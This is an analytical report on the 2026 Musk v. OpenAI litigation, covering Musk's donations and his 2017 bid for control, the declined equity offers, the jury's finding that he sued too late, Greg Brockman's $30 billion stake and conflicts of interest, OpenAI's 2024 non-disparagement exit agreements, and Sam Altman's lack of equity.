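Musk testified that he gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports that he gave the money between December 2015 and May 2017, although Bloomberg reports that he kept paying the rent until 2020. Coverage from earlier in the lawsuit gave higher totals, over $44 million in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) and around $45 million in Fortune (2025).

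OpenAI had expected much more from Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Explains Why He Declined Millions In OpenAI Shares* reports that Musk, Altman and other backers jointly committed $1 billion in 2015, while OpenAI's trial lawyer, William Savitt, treated the $1 billion as Musk's own pledge. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026), Musk answered that he had also lent OpenAI his reputation and that his contributions of all kinds were worth more than $100 million.

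OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, made in November 2017. According to the notes, Musk complained that he had expected to be one donor among many but was supplying 70% of the cash. If his $38 million was 70%, the other donors had given about $16 million in total.

Musk had doubted from the start that OpenAI should be a charity. In a November 2015 email to Altman, he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. He also disliked a plan to combine a nonprofit salary with stock in Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman then ran, because it "muddies the alignment of incentives". OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others to answer Musk's lawsuit, so it probably left out the ones that help him most.

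### The 2017 talks about a majority stake

By mid-2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that a nonprofit might no longer be enough, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. On 15 September Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reports that Musk told a jury in 2026 that the talks were only "brainstorming" and that the new company had proved unnecessary.

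Accounts differ on how much of OpenAI Musk wanted. On 4 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. Altman testified that the figure was 90% (DW, 2026). Musk may have asked for different amounts at different times. Either stake would have given him a majority, but he would have kept it much longer with 90%. If every funding round gives new investors 20% of the company, an owner who starts with 55% drops below half after one round, while one who starts with 90% does so after three.

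Musk told the jury that it made sense for him to have control of OpenAI at first because he expected to supply nearly all the money. He said later investors would have diluted his stake, as they had at Tesla, where he once had a majority and now owns about 15%. He still runs Tesla, however, so the comparison is weak evidence that dilution would have ended his control of OpenAI.

In an email of 13 September 2017, Musk proposed to appoint four directors to OpenAI's board, alongside Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The board would then grow to about 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with. But nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority for as long as he liked. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give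 up control. Altman also said that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children.

OpenAI also says that Musk told the others he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026). Even so, he and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they had not objected sooner because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

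This was an unusually plain admission of a conflict of interest. Neither man owned any part of the new company yet, but the prospect of a stake had stopped them from pressing the question of who would control AGI.

Musk ended the talks within minutes. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding" for their startup. He used almost the same words in court more than eight years later.

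### His departure in 2018

OpenAI says that Musk then set conditions through Zilis. He wanted two more board seats, and he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to quit for a time and not to recruit colleagues if they left. They never agreed. In January 2018 he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which the others did not want, and in February he resigned.

Musk's stated reason at the time was a possible future conflict of interest, because Tesla was developing its own AI. IBTimes UK notes that he later cited disagreements with the OpenAI team instead. Altman told the jury that Musk had lost confidence in OpenAI's prospects, according to Quartz (2026). Musk's emails support Altman's account. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant against Google without dramatic change, and told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget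 it".

Whatever his main reason, Musk did have a conflict of interest. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked for a team to help with Tesla's self-driving software. Four OpenAI staff spent significant time on the work, and Tesla then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. If that account is right, Musk, a director of the charity, was using its staff to help a company in which he owned shares. OpenAI's 2019 rules on directors' stakes would not have covered shares in Tesla.

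### Two offers, and whether they were gifts

OpenAI sent Musk an advance copy of its March 2019 announcement of the capped partnership. OpenAI says his only request was that the announcement state explicitly that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

OpenAI says it offered Musk a stake when it set up the partnership. At trial, Altman described the offer as a chance to invest. According to The American Bazaar, Altman testified that Musk refused because he would no longer invest in any startup he did not control. On that account, Musk would have had to pay for his stake like any other investor.

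Altman seems to have been unsure of the details by October 2022. In messages that OpenAI later published, he appears to ask Zilis, by then a member of OpenAI's board, whether she had already offered Musk "the stock thing". She replied that Musk had declined, that she did not recall what they had decided to do about it, and that she thought Altman had asked Musk directly. The published messages include no price or number of shares. Zilis was not a neutral intermediary, since she was also an executive at Musk's companies, is the mother of four of his children, and kept him informed about OpenAI after he left.

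Altman was asking because Musk had just complained to him about Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment, calling it a "bait and switch". Altman wrote back, "I agree this feels bad". He reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped partnership, and said it would still be happy to provide it. He also defended the structure, saying it let the board cancel all equity if safety required.

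Musk would most likely have had to pay for the equity on both occasions rather than receive it as a gift. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) describes the 2022 offer as an opportunity to buy stock, whereas Michigan Public calls it an offer to take a stake. In 2022 Altman was renewing the earlier offer, which he described under oath as an option to invest. None of these accounts clearly describes free shares.

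The price matters nearly as much. If, for example, units that cost $10 million in 2019 had been worth $100 million by 2022, selling them to Musk at the old price would have amounted to a $90 million gift. Musk may have felt that OpenAI owed him the terms an early investor would get. His complaint evidently mentioned an "A and B round", the usual names for a startup's early share sales, and Altman told Zilis he did not know what that meant. Musk seems to have been comparing his donations with the money that a startup's first investors put in.

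### "Unethical/illegal" and "like a bribe"

In 2024 Musk wrote on X that he did not see how OpenAI's structure could be legal. He added that OpenAI had offered him shares at various points, but that accepting them "seemed unethical/illegal". In 2026 he testified that a nonprofit should not have a valuation or equity holders, and said that Altman's offer "felt like a bribe".

If OpenAI had offered Musk free shares as thanks for his donations, he would have had good reason to refuse. A donor who deducts a gift from his taxes and then receives shares for it has in effect made a tax-subsidised investment, and Savitt questioned Musk at trial about the tax deductions from his donations.

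Giving a founder free shares could also have counted as private inurement, the improper use of a charity's assets to benefit insiders. Musk had left the board by 2019, so a court might not have regarded him as an insider, but giving valuable property to a rich man for nothing would still not have served the nonprofit's charitable purpose. A free stake would also have come at the nonprofit's expense. If OpenAI had treated Musk's $38 million as a first-round investment, with returns capped at 100 times the amount invested, he could have collected up to $3.8 billion before the nonprofit received any profit above the caps.

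OpenAI could have tried to justify giving Musk free shares as payment for his work. Musk says he recruited key people, including Sutskever, and used his contacts to get computing power. A charity may pay a reasonable amount for such services. But OpenAI would have had to show that the shares were worth no more than the services, and it would have been hard to defend paying a volunteer years later for work nobody had agreed to pay for.

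Past donors can buy shares at a fair price without raising any of these problems, as long as they get no discount for their gifts. Altman probably offered to sell Musk shares, so calling the offer "illegal" is too strong unless the price was set low as a favour. Musk's wider doubt about the structure is also weak, because US law lets a charity control a business that has other investors.

The ethical objection is more persuasive, but Musk did not apply it consistently. In 2017 he was willing to own most of a for-profit OpenAI. He also told the jury that he could accept a for-profit arm if it served the nonprofit and capped investors' profits, and the 2019 partnership formally met both conditions. His objection fits 2022 better, when Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion, up from its original $1 billion, and the for-profit had, he said, become "the main thing".

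Musk's remark about a bribe also refers to 2022, and the timing makes it understandable. Altman mentioned the stake in reply to an angry message from Musk, a famous donor, presumably in part to placate him. Even at full price, the purchase could have been a valuable favour, because OpenAI's valuation, which Musk testified was $20 billion when he complained, had reached $80 billion by early 2024. But Altman had made the same offer years before, when Musk had much less to complain about, and nothing in the published messages makes it conditional on Musk's silence.

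### How a stake would have affected the lawsuit

Accepting a stake would probably have made it harder for Musk to argue that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Investors signed documents acknowledging how the partnership worked, and OpenAI's lawyers could have shown his signature to the jury as proof of consent. He would also have profited from the conduct he was condemning. De Vynck's *All of Musk’s claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial* reports that Musk wanted the court to return all equity in the for-profit company to the nonprofit. That would have included any shares he held. If he had paid for shares, he could still have sued, but the argument "I gave them free funding" would have been much less effective.

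On the other hand, a stake might have given Musk a stronger legal position. A donor usually has no contract, so he had to argue that his gifts created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. Fortune reported in 2025 that without such a trust he would have had no standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring. An investor in the partnership would at least have had a signed agreement that put the mission first, even if it required little of the nonprofit.

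The case was decided on when Musk knew enough to sue, and refusing the stake did not help him on that issue. The 2019 equity offer and his request to be named as having no financial interest both showed that he had known about the for-profit arm for years.

### OpenAI's explanation: control and rivalry

According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to control the organisation, left when he could not, and attacked it once he had a competing company. He founded xAI in March 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI attributes his lawsuits to jealousy, regret at having left and a desire to derail a competitor.

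The refusals do little to show who is right. Musk would have declined the stake if he thought it improper, but also if he cared mainly about control, since the partnership's investors had no say in choosing the nonprofit's directors. Greed explains the refusals less well, because he passed up an investment that could have been very profitable.

The 2017 emails are better evidence, and they support OpenAI's account of what Musk wanted then. His choice of a for-profit form for xAI also makes it hard to believe that he objects in principle to private ownership of advanced AI. When lawyers asked about this, he said that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial. He said he objected to starting something as a nonprofit and then converting it, which he compared to having your cake and eating it too. This position is coherent and fits Glaeser and Shleifer's warning about founders who convert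 a nonprofit and cash in.

In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which the board rejected. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the bid contradicted the spirit of Musk's lawsuit, according to DW. It is odd to argue that a charity's assets must not serve private owners while trying to buy them. But one can defend the bid as a way to set a minimum price, since the nonprofit was then deciding what its control was worth. Eight months later the nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion and kept control, which was a better deal for it than Musk's offer.

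Musk therefore had a strong financial interest in what happened to OpenAI, even though he owned none of it. His company xAI would gain if OpenAI had to return its investors' equity or lose its leaders. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called it "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers described. OpenAI's leaders had at least as much money at stake in the opposite outcome. These motives don't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors.

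### The 2026 trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. His November 2024 complaint made 26 claims. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, because she considered it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial, leaving two claims for the jury.

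Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He also accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust. The judge had already rejected an unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had no contract-like relationship with the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

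Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the October 2025 recapitalisation. He also sought between $130 billion and $150 billion, according to news reports. The money was to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, not to him (AP, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*, 2026). His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. That is about 35 times the $3.8 billion those donations could have earned under the original cap for first-round investors.

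On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk filed his federal complaint in August 2024, so he needed to show that he had no reason to sue before August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps. Microsoft's return was still capped after that investment. He told the jury that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from knowing that they have stolen it.

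OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk had reacted in 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and he testified that Altman had reassured him by text message. The jury found that he knew about the conduct at issue as early as 2021, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

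The verdict form required the jurors to stop there. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes the two sides' opposing interpretations. Savitt called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's accounts to be stories, not facts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that the jury had made no finding on breach of charitable trust. Molo is right about the scope of the verdict, but Savitt has a narrower point, because the jurors did reject Musk's account of when he realised what was happening.

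So the court never decided whether Musk's emails and gifts created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI breached it by building a large business. It also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, although the jury had heard that Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. Before the trial, the judge had found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had actual knowledge of wrongdoing, but this meant only that the question should go to trial.

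### The appeal and the remaining claims

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He complained that the judge had given anyone a licence to loot charities if they could keep it quiet for a few years. But OpenAI announced its partnership in 2019, so the complaint fits his own case poorly.

*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would have difficulty on appeal because when the time limit expired was a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. The unusual use of an advisory jury could also complicate an appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so an appeal would have to concentrate on the judge's own decision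 (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

Musk could not appeal immediately because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the two claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), as of 10 August the judge had not done so and Musk had not filed a formal notice of appeal.

The unfinished part of the case is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them and by making exclusive deals on technology and computing power. In June the judge expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for further argument. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects, which Musk and xAI deny. On 1 July the judge appointed R. David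 Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate. According to MLex (2026), the talks cover every claim that has not reached a final judgment, so a settlement could also end the dispute over the charity before an appeals court considers it.

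## Greg Brockman and the OpenAI staff who accepted stakes

The trial also produced the first public figure for a stake held by an OpenAI founder. Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and president, testified on 4 May 2026. According to Quartz, he agreed that his stake was worth more than $20 billion, and then that it was "closer to $30 billion". He had put none of his own money into the company. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation at the time as $852 billion, so Brockman owned about 3.5% of it.

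Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Brockman wanted to get rich, betrayed the nonprofit to do so, and kept quiet about his financial interests. There is good evidence that Brockman wanted money, but weaker evidence that he broke a duty or hid anything.

### When OpenAI granted the stake

Brockman testified that he received the stake in 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* dates it to 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm. The two articles may describe the same grant. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that in 2018 the board approved an agreement to form OpenAI LP, the capped partnership that OpenAI announced in March 2019.

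Brockman was a director at the time, and the press coverage does not make clear whether he voted on his own stake or recused himself. OpenAI's 2019 rule barred directors with a stake from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But nobody held a stake before the first grants, so the published rule would not have stopped a director from approving a stake he was about to receive. Charities usually guard against this by having directors who will receive nothing set the pay and record their reasons. Such a record would do much to clear Brockman, while a vote for his own stake would be strong evidence against him.

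Brockman told the court that when he received the stake, there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed financially. This matters because the fair test of whether a charity overpaid an insider is what the payment was worth at the time. A stake that was later worth $30 billion may have been reasonable pay in 2019.

The return cap makes the present $30 billion figure harder to explain. Sacra put the cap for OpenAI's earliest employees at 100 times. If that meant 100 times the value at grant, Brockman's units would have had to be worth at least $300 million at the start to pay him that much. That seems implausible, since the nonprofit's own contribution to the partnership was worth $60.8 million on paper. Perhaps his cap followed a different formula, or he received more units later at a higher valuation. Otherwise, the October 2025 recapitalisation must have lifted his stake far above its old limit.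 He was still OpenAI's president then, but he had no vote on the recapitalisation because he had lost his board seat in November 2023, when the directors fired Altman.

### The journal as evidence of motive

Brockman's $30 billion stake gives him a strong reason to protect OpenAI's value today, but it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2017. Molo had better evidence in Brockman's personal journal, which Musk's lawyers had obtained before the trial. Brockman wrote in it that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

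He wrote this while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) quotes the lines just before it, in which Brockman called this the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Sherwood News dates the entry to August 2018, but Musk had left by then, and other reports say 2017. Brockman told the jury that he had been weighing whether the founders should accept Musk's terms or reject them, in which case Musk would start his own AI company and they would start theirs.

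Brockman said that $1 billion was an outcome that would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. Under one proposal that autumn, Musk would have held a bare majority, and Brockman and Sutskever would have had 11% each. An 11% stake is worth $1 billion when the company is worth about $9.1 billion, or somewhat more once new investors dilute the stake. Brockman's target was therefore ambitious but not absurd for a technology startup.

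Brockman's journal shows that he wanted to be very rich and thought about it while deciding how OpenAI should be organised. In a September 2017 email, he and Sutskever also admitted that the prospect of equity had kept them from objecting to Musk's control. The journal makes his statement that OpenAI showed no sign of financial success in 2018 less convincing, though he could have hoped for a fortune while thinking it unlikely.

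Still, money was not Brockman's only motive. He and Sutskever risked their 11% stakes by objecting to Musk's control, and when the talks collapsed they went back to working for a charity in which they owned nothing. Someone who cared only about money might have signed without objecting, unless he expected better terms without Musk.

### Did Brockman break a duty?

Brockman confirmed in court that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, which legally required him to put its interests ahead of his own. To prove a breach, Molo had to show that Brockman not only wanted money but acted against the nonprofit, for example by deceiving one of its donors or taking value that belonged to it.

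As evidence of deception, Musk's side relied on notes Brockman made on 6 November 2017. He wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". The sentence is conditional and gives a reason for not making the promise, although The Next Web reported it as Brockman calling his public commitment to the nonprofit a lie. OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever never gave Musk the commitment he demanded, because they might not have been able to keep it.

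In a more damaging line of the notes, Brockman predicted that if OpenAI became a for-profit, Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". By writing "correctly", he conceded that the accusation would be true. He also wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him.

Brockman told the jury that the remark about stealing concerned a plan to remove Musk from the board. Lopatto and Field found this believable because OpenAI's lawyers showed other journal lines, such as "real decision is fire Elon". But the notes also mention converting the organisation, so Brockman was probably thinking about both. He and Sutskever did not remove Musk, who resigned in February 2018 and received the partnership's terms before OpenAI announced them. This was not the secret conversion Brockman had worried about, though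 it left Musk outside a for-profit that the others had wanted.

In January 2026, when the judge refused to decide the case without a trial, she wrote that the notes "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage she had to consider only whether a jury could reasonably think so. The jury later rejected Musk's claims because they were filed too late, and did not decide whether Brockman had intended to deceive.

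In his best-known line of questioning, Molo asked why Brockman had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit if $1 billion was enough. Lopatto (2026) reports that Molo kept at this for about five minutes and got only "weird non-answers". Brockman eventually conceded that he had not given the money back. WIRED quotes him as saying that he and others had built OpenAI through "blood, sweat, and tears" after Musk left.

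The question was effective in court, but it proves little about a breach. Brockman had no duty to return any of the stake if the board granted it properly, and an improper grant would be a problem for the whole stake, including the first billion.

Brockman also failed to keep a much smaller promise. In a 2015 email asking Marissa Mayer, then the head of Yahoo, for a donation, he wrote that he would give $100,000 himself, but he never did. Sherwood News reports that he said he had asked Altman how to donate his money and was waiting for an answer. It places this reply in the exchange about the $29 billion, but *OpenAI President Discloses His Stake In the Company Is Worth $30 Billion* links it to the unpaid $100,000, which seems more likely. The amount is trivial compared with his stake, but he had used the pledge to encourage Mayer to give.

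### "Secondary to the mission"

Brockman said in his defence that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission" (quoted by SiliconANGLE) and that OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. He testified that the nonprofit had received less than $150 million from donors. By the time of the trial, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the founders emptied the charity, but a weaker one to the claim that they took too much, because a charity can become very rich and still receive less than its fair share. Brockman's stake alone equals about 15% of the nonprofit's.

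The stakes are best judged against how the nonprofit would have done if it had offered its leaders less. According to the November 2017 notes, Altman told Brockman and Sutskever that if they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. This supports OpenAI's argument that it needed stakes to keep its researchers, since losing both men could have hurt the nonprofit far more than granting their units did. It also means that the personal preferences of two people who stood to gain helped decide the structure of a charity. Without knowing what Brockman would have accepted, nobody can say how much of his $30 billion the nonprofit could have kept.

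### Shares in companies that deal with OpenAI

Brockman also owns stakes in at least four companies that have deals with OpenAI: the chipmaker Cerebras, the computing provider CoreWeave, the payments company Stripe, where he worked before OpenAI, and Helion Energy, a fusion startup that Altman backs. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that he held Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company.

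In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of chips from Cerebras, and the deal raised Cerebras's valuation to $23 billion. Brockman accepted that it might have made his own shares more valuable. According to Sherwood News, he took part in OpenAI's discussions about Cerebras and CoreWeave, and believed he had disclosed his stakes to Shivon Zilis, a member of OpenAI's board. If so, recusing himself would have been safer than relying on disclosure.

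Telling Zilis could not have been enough for the 2025 deal, because she had left the board around the time Musk launched xAI in 2023. Lopatto reports that all four companies appear on Brockman's financial disclosures, so he declared them in writing at some point. The trial coverage does not make clear who received those disclosures, or whether anyone used them to keep him out of a decision. Molo got Brockman to admit that he had no proof of telling Musk, but Musk left the board in 2018 and had no role in approving later deals.

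Brockman's large stake in OpenAI gives him some reason not to favour these companies at its expense. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion and each company's value changed by that amount, Brockman would lose about $35 million through his 3.5% of OpenAI. He would gain overall only if he owned more than 3.5% of Cerebras. This is Jensen and Meckling's argument for ownership. However, a big contract can raise a supplier's valuation by much more than the overpayment, and the incentive protects OpenAI's shareholders rather than its mission.

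### The share in Altman's family office

In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share in his family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. The share was worth $10 million at the time. Lopatto, in *OpenAI's president does "all the things," except answer a question*, puts it at 1%, which would value the whole firm at about $1 billion.

The share was part of Brockman's pay for working at OpenAI. The Verge's *Brockman and Altman's alliance?* quotes him explaining to Musk, "We ran out of YC stock fulfilling others' offers." Musk had objected in 2015 to paying OpenAI staff with YC (Y Combinator) stock. The arrangement saved the nonprofit money, but it meant one director was privately paying another for work they both owed to the nonprofit.

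Musk learned of the arrangement in 2017 from Jared Birchall, the head of his family office. Altman had mentioned it to Birchall, who wrote to Musk that Altman had compensated Brockman "on the side". Birchall warned that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks, and Brockman explained the arrangement. When Molo asked in 2026 whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

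Birchall had a point. In 2017 Brockman held no stake in OpenAI, so $10 million from Altman was a large financial tie to one side of the founders' dispute over control. It also gave him an indirect interest in Altman's other investments. When the board fired Altman in November 2023 and removed Brockman as a director, Brockman quit and began planning a new company with Altman. But the two had been close since before OpenAI existed, and by 2023 Brockman's stake in OpenAI must have mattered far more to him than 1% of Altman's investments, so his loyalty would be easy to explain without the gift.

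Molo called the arrangement a side deal that Musk had not known about. That was true at first, but Musk learned of it at some point in 2017, while he was still a director. Brockman and Altman should have told Musk sooner, since he had good reason to want to know. If they had meant to keep it from him, however, Altman would hardly have told the man who ran Musk's finances.

The public had no figure for Brockman's stake until he disclosed under oath that it was worth $30 billion, so people could not judge how much he stood to gain when he defended OpenAI's structure. The board that granted the stake knew about it, and OpenAI had announced in 2019 that staff and some directors could hold one. As a private company, OpenAI did not have to publish each person's holding. WIRED reports that in the year before he testified, Brockman had also given millions to political groups promoting AI and President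 Trump, and had described the spending as connected to OpenAI's mission. People could have weighed that explanation better if they had known about the stake.

### The 2024 exit agreements

Brockman's holding is unusually large, but many of his colleagues also became rich. WIRED reports that OpenAI employees together hold about 25% of the company, which would be worth $213 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Before the recapitalisation, they held profit units, and in May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had used those units to stop former staff from criticising it.

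Willison (2024) quotes the original report by the news site Vox, which said that people leaving OpenAI received an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

Under these agreements, OpenAI could take back pay that people had already earned unless they made a new promise on the way out.

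Vox later reported that after a former employee declined to sign the first version and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Tender offers were the main way to turn the units into cash, so a person excluded from them would keep the units but might wait many years to receive any money.

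Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, and he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He expected to lose his units, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He still had a separate duty to keep the company's secrets.

OpenAI retreated within a week of the Vox report. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the units he had been prepared to lose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*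 (2024) reports that OpenAI also released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it would drop such clauses from its standard exit paperwork.

### How a stake can restrain speech

Altman said that OpenAI never took anyone's units. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because OpenAI had no reason to carry it out against people who signed and stayed silent.

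Suppose a former employee has vested units worth $2 million and knows of a safety problem. If speaking out would reduce OpenAI's value by 1%, the employee would lose $20,000, which many people would accept. If there is also a 10% chance that OpenAI cancels the units, the expected loss rises by about $200,000, and someone whose savings are mostly in those units risks losing most of them. The benefits of the warning go mainly to other people.

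The ban on mentioning the agreement made the problem worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was satisfied with OpenAI's conduct or afraid of losing money. Journalists and regulators who took the silence as reassuring would have been relying on evidence that OpenAI had helped to produce.

Kokotajlo's refusal carried more weight than Musk's because Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned, while Musk could decline OpenAI shares and remain one of the richest people in the world. That risk is good evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the company.

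OpenAI's power over the units restrained staff more than their ownership of them did. A former employee of an ordinary listed company can criticise its management and sell their vested shares the next day. OpenAI could threaten to block sales because its units did not trade on a public market. Brockman told the court that he believed OpenAI was exploring a stock market listing, which would let former staff sell their shares without waiting for the company's invitation.

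## Sam Altman, a chief executive without equity

Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019 without owning shares or profit units in it. His salary in 2024 was $66,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Mint republished in April 2026, while Brockman holds a stake worth about $30 billion. Altman used to say that he had enough money and did the job because he loved it, but in late 2026 he said that refusing a stake had been a mistake. He also has large investments in other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI.

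### Why Altman took no stake

Robison (2023) reports in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman initially held no stake so that a majority of the nonprofit's directors would stay independent of the company. OpenAI's 2019 limit on how many directors could hold stakes did not force Altman to refuse one, but his refusal left room for others, such as Brockman. The limit became tighter as the board shrank. By November 2023 it had six members, so at most two could hold stakes, and Brockman held one.

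Refusing profit units also preserved Altman's vote, because a chief executive who held them would have had to recuse himself from some of the most important decisions. The 2019 rules counted him as disinterested whatever he owned elsewhere.

By 2023 Altman was giving more personal reasons for holding no equity. At a Bloomberg conference that June he said he already had "enough money" and still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, including its impact, access to interesting conversations and an interesting life. He said he had wondered about taking a single share so that people would stop asking.

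Altman's personal reasons explain his lack of equity better than the board rule does. The October 2025 recapitalisation replaced the rule with conditions that do not forbid directors to own shares, and Altman still took none. According to Bloomberg, he testified in 2026 that he donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. This makes his claim that he did not want money from OpenAI more believable, though he could afford to give this money away more easily than most of his staff could.

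### The Senate testimony and the Y Combinator interest

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI."

Altman did have an indirect interest. Y Combinator, which he used to run, owns part of OpenAI, and Altman owned a share of a Y Combinator fund. That December, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, wrote that Altman's statement was "only half the truth" and that Altman should have disclosed the rest. Altman confirmed the interest in court in May 2026, when Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked why he had not mentioned it to the Senate. Tech Brew reports that Altman's lawyers later complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations"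 in Molo's questioning.

Altman's interest through Y Combinator is probably small beside his other wealth. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, cites one unnamed source who put Y Combinator's stake at about 0.6% of OpenAI, or just over $5 billion at the $852 billion valuation. Altman's share of that stake is not public. If he owned 1% of it, he would have about $51 million, and if he owned 5%, about $256 million. Forbes estimated his fortune at $4 billion in May 2026.

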